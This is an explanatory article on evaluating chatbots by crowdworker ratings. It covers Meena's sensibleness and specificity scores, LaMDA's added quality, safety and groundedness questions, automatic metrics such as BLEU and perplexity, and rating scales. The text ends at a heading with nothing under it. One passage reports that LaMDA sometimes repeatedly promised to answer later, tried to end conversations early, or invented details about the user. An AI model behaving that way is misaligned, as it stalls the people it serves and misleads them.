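# Evaluating chatbots by crowdworker rating: questions, instructions, agreement and what the ratings measure

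## What crowdworker rating of chatbots is and why it is used

Crowdworker rating is a method of evaluating chatbots, which are computer programs that converse in ordinary language. A research team or company recruits people through an online platform, such as Amazon Mechanical Turk or Prolific, and pays them to read or hold conversations with a chatbot and label its replies. Labels from many people on many replies are combined into a score for the chatbot. A rater is anyone who labels replies for an evaluation, including students, experts and volunteers. A crowdworker is a rater who gets work and pay through a platform or labeling company. A user talks to a chatbot for their own purposes and without pay.

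Human rating of chatbots spread quickly in the late 2010s. Liang and Li (2021), in *Towards Standard Criteria for human evaluation of Chatbots*, searched six conferences on language technology for chatbot papers that used human raters and named the qualities being rated. They found 6 such papers from 2016 and 41 from 2020.

### One reply, from screen to score

*Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020) presented Google's chatbot Meena together with a yes-or-no rating scheme, which Google later extended for Meena's successor, LaMDA. The paper includes some of the conversations and their labels. In one, a speaker asks for the other's favorite island in the world, the other names Fiji, and the first asks what is nice about it. Meena had to supply the next line and produced "Just a beautiful place".

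A rater reads the conversation so far and the new reply, then judges whether the reply makes sense. Raters are instructed to use common sense and to answer no if the reply is confusing, illogical, out of context, factually wrong or otherwise seems off. If the rater answers yes, they then judge whether the reply is specific to this conversation. Meena's line about Fiji was labelled "sensible" and "not specific", since the same words would suit almost any island. Asked the same question as Meena, an older chatbot called Cleverbot replied "The title is self explanatory", which was labelled neither sensible nor specific.

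One person's yes is weak evidence, so in the main test five crowdworkers labeled each reply. Crowdworkers do not always agree, so a team needs a rule for combining their answers. Adiwardana and colleagues took the majority vote for some of the chatbots they compared. The main test had 1,477 conversation openings, so crowdworkers gave 7,385 answers per chatbot on whether its replies made sense. The team reduced these answers to the percentage of replies that made sense, then averaged it with the matching percentage for specificity to get its main score. In free conversation, the full version of Meena scored 79% and human speakers scored 86%.

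### The choices behind a rating

The Fiji conversation is an example of static evaluation, in which every system responds to the same fixed openings and raters judge the responses. In interactive evaluation, people converse freely with the chatbot and raters judge its replies. Meena's interactive conversations began with "Hi!" from the chatbot and ran for 14 to 28 turns on any topic. There were 100 conversations for each version of the model, enough for at least 700 labeled replies. Fixed openings put all systems through the same test, but the result depends on who chose the openings. Free conversation avoids that problem, but no two chatbots face the same conversation.

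Raters can judge one reply at a time or a whole dialogue. Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, note that reply-by-reply rating draws attention to small differences, while a conversation may be better or worse than the sum of its parts. If a chatbot asks the same friendly question five times, each reply may look fine alone, but someone rating single replies can still catch the repetition if the screen shows the earlier conversation. Mousavi, Roccabruna and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of Response Generation Models*, chose single replies for a rating protocol they published for reuse, partly because rating each reply separately captures contradictions and repetitions.

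The rater may be the person who held the conversation or an onlooker who reads it afterwards. Onlookers are cheaper, and many of them can rate the same transcript. For *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026) hired 124 Prolific workers to read 200 finished dialogues about movie recommendations. They asked the workers to take the viewpoint of the person looking for a movie, and aimed for at least five ratings per dialogue. Müller and colleagues point out that this common practice assumes an outsider can infer from a transcript how the conversation felt to someone in it, and that researchers have hardly tested this assumption.

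Evaluations also differ in the form of the answer. A rater can judge one system alone, with a yes or no or on a Likert scale (a numbered scale, usually from 1 to 5), or make a pairwise comparison by picking the better of two replies or two conversations. This choice can change the result considerably. Smith and colleagues tested two chatbots that were identical except that one had a minimum reply length. When crowdworkers saw two whole conversations side by side and chose which speaker they would prefer for a long conversation, the chatbot with the longer replies won 77% of the time. When crowdworkers scored each chatbot separately from 1 to 5, the same chatbot won only 58% of the simulated match-ups. However, separate scoring was slightly better than side-by-side judging at telling a large model from a small one, and no method was best for every pair of systems.

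Finally, researchers have to decide which quality to ask about, and their choices have been inconsistent. Liang and Li counted more than 27 criteria in 105 papers. "Overall quality" was the most common, used in 40 papers, and few papers used exactly the same set. In nearly half of the papers that reported "fluency", the question was actually about grammar or naturalness, so two published fluency scores may measure quite different things.

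### Why people do the rating

For a program that books restaurants, a computer can check whether the booking went through. Open-ended conversation has no such goal to check. Researchers therefore borrowed automatic scores from machine translation and summarization, which compare a program's text with a reference text written by a person. The best known is BLEU. It counts n-grams, runs of n consecutive words, and works out what share of them the two texts have in common. For runs of up to N words, the score is

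BLEU-N = b × exp(β₁ log P₁ + … + β_N log P_N)

where Pₙ is the overlap for runs of n words, the β are weights, usually equal, and b is a penalty for short texts. With equal weights this is a geometric mean, so zero overlap at any length brings the whole score to zero, unless the software adds a small constant to prevent it.

Good replies to the same remark may have no words in common, unlike translations of the same sentence, which tend to share words. *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) gives an example in which a friend suggests going to see a movie. The reference reply declines and proposes something active, while a chatbot's reply accepts gladly and mentions a new film about Turing. Both are fine answers, but they share no words, so the chatbot's BLEU score is 0.

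Liu and colleagues then measured how often this matters. They took 20 conversations from Twitter and 20 from a technical help forum for the Ubuntu operating system, with five candidate replies to each: one drawn at random, three picked or written by computer models, and one written by a person. Twenty-five volunteers from a computer science department rated how appropriate each reply was, from 1 to 5. The researchers dropped the ratings of two volunteers who agreed too little with the rest. The table gives the rank correlation of several automatic scores with the human ratings, where 1 means the same ordering of replies and 0 means no relation.

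| Compared with human ratings | Twitter | Ubuntu |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-2 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| METEOR (overlap, counting synonyms) | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| ROUGE (longest shared word sequence) | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Average of word meanings, as vectors | 0.23 | −0.14 |
| One half of the raters against the other half | 0.95 | 0.96 |

None of the Ubuntu correlations for automatic scores differs reliably from zero. The Twitter correlation for BLEU-4 makes it look better than it is, because only four examples scored above one billionth and the correlation came from the small constant that keeps scores above zero. The last row compares the pooled ratings of two groups, which agree far better than the ratings of two individuals would. The test also gave each automatic score only one reference reply. BLEU's designers meant it for several references and for whole collections of text, but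 chatbot researchers usually had only one reference.

These results are from 2016, and the replies came from models that are now very old, but the difficulty remains. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026), five people judged each of thousands of replies, many of them from recent models such as GPT-5. One question was how closely the reply matched the content of a line by a professional writer, which should suit a word-overlap score. Yet two versions of ROUGE correlated with the answers at only 0.34 and 0.24. LLM judges, which are language models that rate replies in place of people, reached between 0.23 and 0.40. The best single measure, which compared meanings using vectors, reached 0.58.

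Perplexity, an automatic measure, had looked much better in the Meena work. It measures how well a model predicts the words that people actually wrote, and lower is better. Across versions of Meena, it accounted for 93% of the variation in the interactive score. But those versions were all closely related, and perplexity describes a model's predictions, whereas raters judge its replies. Smith and colleagues observe that changing how a chatbot picks its words can shift human ratings dramatically while perplexity stays nearly the same. Perplexity also can't be calculated for a chatbot that runs on hand-written rules.

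Researchers can ask trained experts, users or crowdworkers to rate a chatbot. Experts agree with one another more and notice smaller differences, according to Smith and colleagues, but they are harder to hire, and other laboratories cannot easily repeat the work with similar experts. Users have a real interest in the conversation, but a team must run a public product to get their ratings, and what users want from it may divert the research from its goals. Crowdworkers are available in large numbers, and another team can hire from the same platform and give the same instructions. However, crowdworkers may have little in common with the chatbot's intended users.

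### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how consistently repeated measurements give the same result, and validity is how well a measurement captures what it is meant to capture. A clock that is always ten minutes fast is reliable, because everyone who looks at it at the same moment reads the same time. It is not valid, because that time is wrong, and agreement among the people reading it does not reveal the error.

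The same holds for chatbot ratings. Adiwardana and colleagues evaluated one version of Meena seven times in each setup, with fresh replies each time. The combined score had a standard deviation of 2 percentage points in static evaluation and 1 point in interactive evaluation. This is good reliability, but it doesn't show whether the score measures good conversation. The near-perfect match between the two halves of the student raters in 2016 is also evidence only of reliability.

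Reliability also depends on what one measures. A score for a whole system averages over hundreds of replies, while the rating of a single dialogue rests on a few people. Müller and colleagues estimated how much of the variation in ratings came from real differences between dialogues rather than from chance or from some raters being stricter than others. For the accuracy of the recommendations, the share was 0.30 for a single rating and 0.69 for the average of about five. For how human the recommender seemed, the shares were only 0.12 and 0.41.

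The validity of a rating depends on its purpose. Onlookers' ratings can be a poor substitute for participants' ratings if the purpose is to learn how much the participant liked the conversation. In *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (Numaya, Moriya and colleagues, 2025), crowdworkers conversed with a chatbot and rated the conversation from 1 to 5, then three others rated the transcript as if they had been the participant. The onlookers' preference ratings correlated with the participants' at 0.14 for conversations about emotional experiences and 0.35 for conversations about factual topics. One participant, who had told the chatbot about an upcoming move, gave the conversation a 1, while the onlookers' average was 3.67. Part of the gap may be due to unreliability, since the onlookers agreed little among themselves, which limits how strongly their ratings could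 correlate with the participants'. The correlations are also rough because there were only about 50 dialogues of each kind.

### Uses in 2025 and 2026

The most visible use is to compare systems. On the website Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, any user can enter a request, see replies from two anonymous models and vote for one. The votes feed a public ranking, as *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) describes. Some researchers instead hire crowdworkers so that they can control who votes. For *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026), researchers recruited 23,404 people through Prolific at £9 an hour to compare 28 models, with set groups by age, ethnicity, politics and country. Other rankings cover particular kinds of work. *DSArena* (2026) ranks models as data science assistants from 2,038 human votes and puts Claude Opus 5 ahead of the runner-up at odds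 of about 2.15 to 1.

Developers also use human judgments to train chatbots. They use records of which reply people preferred to train a preference model, a program that predicts which reply a person would choose, and then adjust the chatbot toward replies that the program scores highly. Researchers also use human ratings to check whether training worked. In *PRISM-X* (2026), a set of experiments on fitting models to individual people, each participant rated four models on sliders from 0 to 100 for preference, engagement and how well the model seemed to know their tastes.

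More recently, researchers have used crowdworker ratings to check the LLM judges that now do much of the rating. *Overview of Dialog System Evaluation Track* (2025) describes a 2025 competition for automatic dialogue evaluation, which scored each entry by its correlation with human ratings. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) tests whether AI assistants support people's control over their own decisions. For this test, 468 Prolific workers rated 900 replies, with about five ratings per reply. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, OpenAI's o3 model scored 0.58 against the workers' average rating, while individual workers scored 0.32 against the average of their fellow workers. The researchers tended to side with o3 in the cases they reviewed where it disagreed with the workers, and suggested that the workers lacked knowledge or time. Other tests compare a judge with only one person's rating of each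 dialogue. Müller and colleagues argue that single ratings are so unstable that a judge which matches them closely has probably learned noise.

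## Yes-or-no rating: sensibleness, specificity and later additions

The two yes-or-no questions about Meena's replies give two percentages. Sensibleness is the share of replies labeled as making sense, and specificity is the share labeled as specific. Their mean is the sensibleness and specificity average (SSA). Google added more questions for LaMDA in 2022.

### The two questions

A reply can fail the first question in many ways, including by contradicting an earlier line. In one test conversation, a speaker says that they like movies, mostly science fiction, and the other speaker asks for their favorite. "I love Back to the Future" makes sense as a reply, but "I don't like movies" contradicts what the speaker just said, although the sentence is fine on its own. A single label covers logic, common sense, consistency and factual accuracy, so it doesn't show which of them a reply lacked.

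The second question is whether a reply is specific. If someone says they love tennis, "That's nice" is not specific, because it would suit dozens of other remarks, but a reply about being a fan of Roger Federer is. Raters skip this question if a reply makes no sense, and the reply then counts as not specific. A chatbot that told the tennis fan that Federer was a great swimmer would therefore fail both questions, even though its reply was clearly a response to a remark about tennis.

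Adiwardana and colleagues chose these two questions after several rounds of pilot studies, before they tested any chatbot. They report that crowdworkers found the two questions easy to understand, that further questions added no information, and that more subjective questions lowered agreement. They do not say which questions they dropped. They suggested empathy, humor and deep reasoning as possible additions.

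### Fixed openings and free conversations

The team called its 1,477 openings for static evaluation the Mini-Turing Benchmark. They began with 315 single lines, such as "How are you?", taken from earlier chatbot research and from transcripts of the Loebner Prize, a contest for human-like chatbots. They then extended these into 500 openings of two lines and 662 of three lines, so the set covers far fewer than 1,477 separate topics. Most of it is small talk about opinions, feelings and hobbies. It has no arithmetic and no factual questions such as how fast a cheetah runs.

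To get a human score to compare with the chatbots', the team had crowdworkers write the next lines and had other crowdworkers label them in the same way.

In interactive evaluation, a crowdworker talks with a partner they know is an experimental chatbot. A Turing test judge instead tries to find out whether the partner is a machine, and a chatbot can gain by being evasive. The conversation lasts 14 to 28 lines, and the crowdworker answers the same two questions about each of the chatbot's lines.

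The team used a different procedure for some systems. Volunteers from inside Google held the conversations with two older chatbots, Mitsuku and XiaoIce, because the team chose to test Mitsuku through its free web app and XiaoIce had no public interface for connecting other programs to it. Volunteers also held 100 conversations with each other to provide a human score. Five crowdworkers then read each of these conversations, and the majority decided each label. Some published scores therefore come from participants and others from onlookers, who may judge the same conversation differently.

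### Why one question was not enough

A trivial program can score well on sensibleness alone. Adiwardana and colleagues showed this with GenericBot, which replies "I don't know" to every question and "ok" to every statement. On the fixed openings, crowdworkers labeled 70% of its replies as sensible, compared with 62% for DialoGPT, a neural chatbot from Microsoft.

GenericBot managed this with short evasions, which are often sensible because people use them too. In the published examples, raters accepted "I don't know" when it was asked for its favorite island, and "ok" as a response to someone who had just named Fiji. They rejected "I don't know" when the question was what is nice about Fiji and the speaker had already called it their favorite.

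Adding the specificity question reverses the ranking. None of GenericBot's replies were specific, so its SSA was (70 + 0) / 2 = 35%. Crowdworkers found 39% of DialoGPT's replies specific, so its SSA was (62 + 39) / 2, or about 51%.

SSA still gives some credit for vagueness. A chatbot whose replies were all sensible but generic would score 50%, just below DialoGPT. GenericBot was also rated only in the static test, where each "I don't know" appears in a new conversation. In a free conversation, a rater who saw that reply repeatedly would probably stop marking it as sensible.

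### The arithmetic of SSA

The rule about replies that make no sense ties the two percentages together. Let S be the share of replies that are sensible, and let q be the share of those sensible replies that are also specific. No other reply can count as specific, so specificity is S × q, and

SSA = (S + Sq) / 2 = S(1 + q) / 2

Sensibleness therefore counts twice, as half of the average and as the upper limit on the other half, specificity. A single reply scores 0 if it makes no sense, ½ if it is sensible but generic, and 1 if it is sensible and specific. SSA is the average of these scores.

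Suppose 80 of a chatbot's 100 replies are sensible and 40 of those are also specific. Its SSA is (80 + 40) / 2 = 60%. If the developers make ten more replies sensible and five of those are also specific, SSA rises to (90 + 45) / 2 = 67.5%. If they instead make ten of the sensible but generic replies specific, it rises only to (80 + 50) / 2 = 65%.

The formula also makes published specificity a poor measure of how vague a chatbot is. A low figure can come from generic replies or from replies that made no sense, and readers need q to tell these apart.

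### Scores in free conversation

The table gives the interactive results from 2020, in percent. The last column is q, calculated here from the two published percentages. A dash means the paper gives only the average as a number.

| | Sensibleness | Specificity | SSA | Specific share of sensible replies (q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97 | 75 | 86 | 77 |
| Meena, full version | — | — | 79 | — |
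| Meena, base version | — | — | 72 | — |
| Cleverbot | 68 | 45 | 56 | 66 |
| Mitsuku | 72 | 40 | 56 | 56 |
| DialoGPT | 57 | 39 | 48 | 68 |
| XiaoIce | 45 | 17 | 31 | 38 |

Mitsuku and Cleverbot have the same SSA, but Mitsuku made sense more often and Cleverbot's sensible replies were more often specific. Sixty-eight percent of DialoGPT's sensible replies were specific, about the same share as for Cleverbot, although the Google team's impression from reading its conversations was that it tended to give brief, generic replies. DialoGPT's specificity score is low mostly because so many of its replies made no sense. Some of that may be due to the code that chooses its words, which the Google team had to write themselves because DialoGPT's developers had not released theirs.

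People did not reach 100% on either question, because they misunderstand each other, miss jokes and sometimes have nothing particular to say. The human score of 86% is also not quite comparable with the chatbots' scores. The volunteers knew they were talking to a person, whereas people who talk to a chatbot sometimes say odd things to find its limits. The chatbots probably faced harder conversations, so the gap of 7 points between people and the full version of Meena may overstate the real difference.

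The comparison with XiaoIce is the weakest. XiaoIce speaks Mandarin, and its developers told the Google team about several problems with the test. The volunteers had no way to clear its memory between conversations, most of them shared one account, and the public app ran a limited version of the system. A second group of four Mandarin speakers labeled 25 of the conversations without knowing the first results and gave it an SSA of 36%, so the low score did not come from only one group of raters. However, XiaoIce's developers had designed it for empathy and long-term use. Volunteers said its replies showed empathy and personality, which neither question measures.

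Cleverbot scored 44% on the fixed openings and 56% in free conversation. Most of the gain was in specificity, which rose from 28% to 45%. Adiwardana and colleagues suggest that Cleverbot could steer free conversations towards topics it handled well. They also point out that greetings and goodbyes, which Cleverbot handled reliably, make up a good part of a 14-line conversation. DialoGPT's scores were similar in the two tests. A chatbot's rank can therefore depend on whether the test lets it influence the conversation.

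### SSA and perplexity

For quick experiments, the Meena team relied on perplexity, the automatic measure of how well a model predicts people's words. For a text of T tokens (words or pieces of words), where pₜ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next,

perplexity = exp(−(log p₁ + … + log p_T) / T)

If a model gives the first token of a two-token text a probability of 1/2 and the second a probability of 1/8, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4. This is the same uncertainty as choosing among four equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. Meena's best version had a perplexity of 10.2, with a vocabulary of about 8,000 tokens.

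The team trained versions of Meena with different sizes, designs and training times, then compared each version's perplexity with its human labels. On the fixed openings, perplexity accounted for 93% of the variation in sensibleness and 94% of the variation in specificity, nearly the same as in free conversation. The relationship was nearly linear. The team suggested that lowering perplexity alone might bring a chatbot to the human score of 86%, although they said it was unclear whether the trend would continue.

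Smith and colleagues point out that earlier research found cases in which perplexity did not follow human ratings. They also object that ratings can change a great deal while perplexity stays nearly the same.

The full version of Meena uses the same trained network as the base version, so its predictions are no better, but it scores 79% instead of 72%. A change in how the program samples words brought the first 2 points. The other 5 came from a rule that discards a candidate reply if it shares a long sequence of words with an earlier line. About a third of the base version's conversations had contained such repetitions towards the end. In another test, drawing 20 candidate replies and keeping the most probable one raised SSA by about 10 points over using a single draw. SSA correlated closely with perplexity among versions that all chose their words in the same way. This is good evidence that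 a better predictor makes a better chatbot if nothing else changes, but perplexity cannot replace raters when developers change other parts of the system.

### LaMDA's additional questions

LaMDA was about 50 times as large as Meena, and at that size the two questions no longer captured all the differences its developers cared about. Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022), in *LaMDA*, give the example of someone asking how to throw a ball. A chatbot could answer that you pick it up and throw it. This makes sense and is specific to the question, so it gets full marks, but it is useless. A better answer explains how to hold the ball, swing the arm and let go.

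The team therefore added interestingness. Raters say yes if a reply would probably catch someone's attention or make them curious, or if it is unexpected, witty or insightful. The ball example is a slightly odd argument for this question, since the better answer is more helpful but not especially witty or surprising. Raters labelled helpfulness only in a separate test, described below.

Raters judge whether a reply is sensible, then specific, then interesting, answering yes, no or maybe to each question. After any answer other than yes, the remaining questions are skipped and count as no. Five crowdworkers label each reply, and it counts as sensible, specific or interesting if at least three of them say yes to that question.

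Because the questions are chained, the later labels are harder to get than they would be under the three-out-of-five threshold alone. Suppose each rater who finds a reply sensible has a 70% chance of also finding it specific. If all five raters find it sensible, the chance that at least three call it specific is about 84%. If only three find it sensible, all three must call it specific, and the chance falls to 34%. A reply that is borderline on the first question is therefore likely to fail the second, even if it is quite specific.

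LaMDA's overall quality score is the average of the percentages of replies rated sensible, specific and interesting. If S is the share of replies that are sensible, q is the share of sensible replies that are specific, and r is the share of specific replies that are interesting, the score is S(1 + q + qr) / 3. Sensibleness therefore affects all three terms and interestingness only one.

Safety has a separate test. The developers wrote a list of rules against, for example, dangerous advice, slurs and harmful misinformation. Three crowdworkers judge whether a reply breaks each rule. The reply counts as safe if, for every rule, at least two of the three answer no. A maybe does not count as a no. Because the votes are counted rule by rule, a reply can pass as safe even if all three crowdworkers object to it, as long as each thinks it breaks a different rule. The test used 1,458 points in conversations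 in which people had tried to provoke unsafe replies, so the results describe behavior under pressure and not in everyday use.

Groundedness is the percentage of replies supported by known, authoritative sources, counting only replies that make claims about the outside world. Statements about an invented personal life, such as having baked three cakes last week, do not count as claims. Three crowdworkers check each reply, and the majority decides. A grounded reply can still be false, because sources can be wrong.

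A chatbot could get a high groundedness score by making very few claims, much as GenericBot got a high sensibleness score by saying very little. The team therefore also reported informativeness, which divides the same number of supported replies by the total number of replies. A reply such as "That's a great idea" lowers informativeness but doesn't affect groundedness.

### LaMDA's results

Thoppilan and colleagues used Meena's 1,477 openings for the three quality questions. They compared pretrained models, which had only learned to predict text, with LaMDA models, which were trained further on crowdworkers' labels and corrections. Sizes are in parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, and all scores are percentages.

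| | Pretrained, 2 billion | Pretrained, 137 billion | LaMDA, 2 billion | LaMDA, 137 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensibleness | 76.6 | 80.2 | 81.8 | 92.3 |
| Specificity | 46.5 | 49.8 | 74.8 | 79.0 |
| Interestingness | 10.8 | 15.8 | 23.4 | 25.7 |
| Safety | 84.8 | 88.0 | 93.8 | 95.2 |
| Groundedness | 45.0 | 57.9 | 53.0 | 73.2 |
| Informativeness | 29.2 | 41.3 | 41.8 | 62.3 |

The small LaMDA model beat the large pretrained model on everything except groundedness. Making the pretrained model almost 70 times larger added less than 4 points to sensibleness and to specificity. This counts against the hope from 2020 that better text prediction alone would bring chatbots to human level. The team estimated that a pretrained model might have to be several orders of magnitude larger still to match LaMDA's sensibleness.

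The two factual measures, informativeness and groundedness, differ only in their denominators, so dividing the first by the second gives the share of replies that made any claim about the world. That share is 71% for the large pretrained model and 85% for the large LaMDA model, so LaMDA's better groundedness did not come from making claims less often.

There is an important qualification to LaMDA's gains in quality. The team had crowdworkers label replies from 6,400 conversations with the three quality questions, and trained LaMDA to predict these labels. When LaMDA responds to someone, it writes several candidate replies, removes those it predicts to be unsafe, and picks the one with the highest value of

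3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting)

where P is the predicted probability of a yes. Human raters then judged the chosen replies with the same three questions. The judgments were new and the gains are real, but they are gains on the qualities that the developers had trained for. Other faults can remain. The team reports that LaMDA sometimes promised again and again to answer a question later, tried to end conversations early, or made up details about the person it was talking to.

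In several charts, LaMDA comes close to a score labeled "Human", and it exceeds that score on interestingness. This baseline is weak. It comes from crowdworkers who replied to a sample of the same test items. They were instructed to be sensible, specific, interesting and safe, and to look facts up, but they had little training and no reward for writing well. Thoppilan and colleagues note that it is hard to be very interesting for limited pay. Outscoring people on a paid writing task is little evidence of how LaMDA compares with someone who enjoys a conversation.

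The same caution applies to comparisons with the earlier study. LaMDA's sensibleness and specificity average 86%, while people scored 82% on the same openings in 2020. But those people were also crowdworkers writing single lines, and the two sets of labels come from separate studies.

The separate test of helpfulness used two more yes-or-no labels. LaMDA played Mount Everest in one version and a music recommender in another, and crowdworkers labeled whether each reply was helpful and whether it fitted the role. As Mount Everest, LaMDA gave helpful replies 65% of the time, and the pretrained model did so 18% of the time. Their replies fitted the role 91% and 85% of the time, so that label alone would have shown little difference between the two models.

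### Use by other teams, and in 2025 and 2026

Other laboratories soon adopted SSA. Bae, Kwak and colleagues (2022), in *Building a Role Specified Open-Domain Dialogue System Leveraging Large-Scale Language Models*, used it for a Korean chatbot that makes regular calls to older people who live alone. Five crowdworkers labeled each line of 100 conversations. The chatbot scored 94% on sensibleness and 77.5% on specificity, for an SSA of 85.75%. That is almost the same as the human score in the Meena study, but the team did not compare the two because they thought the chatbot's fixed role and the Korean questions made comparison difficult. Instead, they recorded 100 calls between people, with workers playing the chatbot's part, and these calls scored 89.22%.

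The same team also had crowdworkers talk to the chatbot, press a "Fix" button whenever it said something unacceptable, and note the reason. The crowdworkers rejected only 1.9% of replies for not making sense, about a third of the 6% that failed on sensibleness in the SSA test of the same system. The people and conversations were different, so the cause is uncertain, but someone in the middle of a conversation may let small lapses pass that an onlooker would mark.

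Researchers still use these labels. *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* (2025) tests ways to train a chatbot from one overall rating per conversation, and its human evaluation keeps Meena's definition of specificity, including the tennis example. Three hundred workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk read a conversation, saw several anonymous candidates for the next line, and ticked which ones did not make sense, which were not specific, which were interesting, and so on.

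Some of the conversations were transcripts of video calls between people. On these, 94% of the replies from an unmodified Llama 2 model counted as sensible, compared with 79% of the replies that people had given. For specificity, the figures were 86% and 76%. In one example, a speaker explains that websites pay them for their opinions. The other person had simply said "All right", while Llama 2 wrote two polished sentences about the value of being heard. People on a video call can nod, mumble and rely on tone of voice, and little of that appears in a transcript. Complete written replies do well on these questions, and modern language models write them very reliably, so the higher scores don't show that the model is better at conversation than people are.

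On a second set of conversations, which a language model had written, every system scored between 93% and 99.7% on sensibleness and between 95% and 99% on specificity, even though the systems were based on older models, Llama 2 and GPT-3.5. Scores this close to the maximum hardly distinguish one system from another. In 2020, chatbots' sensibleness scores differed by dozens of points, but sensibleness no longer separates chatbots in small talk.

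The form of the questions may have pushed the scores up further. Workers ticked replies that did *not* make sense, so a worker who ticked nothing gave every system a perfect score. For interestingness, they ticked the replies that were interesting, so an empty row meant zero, and no system scored above 6% on the second set. Some of the gap between 99% and 6% may come from workers who ticked nothing.

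This study also dropped the rule that links the two original questions. One system was specific in 72% of its replies and sensible in only 69%, which cannot happen in Meena's scheme. The study's specificity scores therefore mean something different from Meena's, even though the definition is identical, and the SSA formula does not apply to them.

Language models now also answer yes-or-no questions about conversations. *SDialog* (2025), a software toolkit for building and testing chatbots, includes LLM judges that return either a yes-or-no answer or a number. The ready-made judges check whether a conversation seems realistic, whether the chatbot refused a request, and whether it stayed in character. A yes-or-no label suits refusals because few responses fall between refusing and complying.

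Many other evaluations from these years use more rating levels or more questions. In *Score Before You Speak* (2025), which tests a way of keeping chatbots consistent with a given personality, four people rated each reply from 1 to 3 for how well it fitted the conversation, with 2 meaning "somewhat relevant". The new method raised the average from 2.35 to 2.61. Scores can still bunch near the top of a three-point scale, as they did for fluency, where the systems scored 2.90 and 2.98.

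*TEA-Bench* (2026) tests chatbots that offer emotional support and scores them on five dimensions. The levels range from rigid replies that show no comprehension to replies no different from those of a human friend. The 2025 competition described in *Overview of Dialog System Evaluation Track* used ten criteria. Two of them, relevance and avoiding repetition, would have fallen under sensibleness in 2020. Others, including empathy, trust and curiosity, were not covered by Meena's two questions.

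## Other ways to ask: scales, comparisons and behavior checklists

A yes-or-no label like Meena's shows whether a reply meets a criterion but not how good the reply is. Researchers therefore also ask raters to give a numerical score, choose between two chatbots, or mark which behaviors on a list occur.

### Likert ratings

A rater using a Likert scale picks a number for one reply or for a whole conversation, and the chatbot's score is the average of the ratings. In ConvAI2, a 2018 competition, for example, people chatted with a program and then rated how much they had enjoyed the conversation from 1 to 4.

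*ACUTE-EVAL* (Li, Weston and Roller, 2019) describes several weaknesses of such scores. Some raters are harsher than others, and some use the whole scale while others stay near the middle. Raters also judge later chatbots against the first ones they saw. Scores from two papers are therefore not comparable, and a team that wants to compare a new chatbot with older ones has to collect new ratings for all of them.

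Smith and colleagues found that their ratings of single chatbots depended heavily on the day they collected them, perhaps because different crowdworkers were online. If a team collects ratings for one chatbot on Monday and another on Thursday, a small gap between the averages may come from a difference in crowdworkers. Smith and colleagues avoided this by collecting ratings for all four of their chatbots at the same time.

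A rating of a whole conversation also gives some replies more weight than others. In the same study, crowdworkers ticked boxes about each reply while they chatted, then rated the conversation from 1 to 5 at the end. The boxes they ticked for later replies predicted the final rating better than those for earlier replies, so they may have remembered the end of the conversation best. Rating every reply avoids this problem but takes much longer.

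### Free numbers and sliders

A scale with five or six steps forces raters to round. Santhanam and Shaikh (2019), in *Towards Best Experiment Design for Evaluating Dialogue System Output*, tested whether finer scales give more consistent ratings. They took 50 Reddit conversations, each with replies from three neural models that are very simple by current standards. Four groups of 40 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk judged how readable and how coherent the replies were, each group in a different format:

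- a Likert scale from 1 to 6
- a number from 0 to 999, relative to a human reply with a fixed value of 100
- a number relative to a human reply whose value came from an automatic formula
- a ranking of the replies from best to worst

The paper calls the two formats with reference replies continuous scales, although workers gave numbers rather than moving a slider. The table shows two measures of reliability. Agreement is high only if raters give the same numbers, while consistency is high if their numbers rise and fall together. The last row gives the correlation between the readability and coherence ratings.

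| | Likert | Relative to 100 | Relative to a computed value | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readability, agreement | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Readability, consistency | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Coherence, agreement | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Coherence, consistency | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Readability with coherence | 0.10 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.50 |

Santhanam and Shaikh conclude that continuous scales are more reliable than Likert scales or rankings. The evidence is strongest for the scale with a fixed reference value of 100, which had the highest figures in every reliability comparison. The scale with a computed reference value did no better than the Likert scale on consistency for coherence. The Likert scale did worst on agreement, but this comparison may be unfair because the researchers normalized the free numbers on a logarithmic scale first. That may have removed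 differences between harsh and lenient raters that remained in the Likert scores.

In the last row, readability and coherence were almost unrelated on the Likert scale but rose and fell together with reference values. Santhanam and Shaikh suspect anchoring, in which people stay too close to a number they have just seen. If workers started from the reference value for both qualities and moved away from it by similar amounts, they would agree with one another without judging the qualities separately. The continuous formats also took about 43 minutes on average, compared with 33 for the Likert scale.

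In *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems* (Ji, Graham and colleagues, 2022), workers chatted with several programs about a topic of their choice, then moved a slider from 0 to 100 for each of seven statements, such as "The conversation with the chatbot was interesting." The slider had labels only at its ends, "strongly disagree" and "strongly agree". The team avoided labels such as "poor" and "good" because people interpret them differently.

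With so many possible values, researchers can correct for each rater's habits. Ji and colleagues converted every score to

z = (score − the worker's average) / the worker's standard deviation

An 80 from a worker who averages 70 with a standard deviation of 10 has a z-score of 1, and so does a 60 from a worker who averages 40 with a standard deviation of 20. Standardizing ratings this way only works if each worker rates several chatbots. Otherwise, a low average could mean either a harsh worker or a bad chatbot.

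The team tested ten chatbots twice, and the overall scores from the two rounds correlated at 0.97. Six of the seven statements each reached about 0.90 or more, while the statement about sounding robotic reached 0.65. This is very good repeatability, but the slider may not be the main reason. There was no Likert group for comparison, and the team discarded the work of 30% of workers in one round and 44% in the other because they failed a quality check. The chatbots also differed widely in quality, which makes a high correlation easier to get. The two rounds gave the same result on statistical significance for 82% of chatbot pairs.

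### Choosing between two replies

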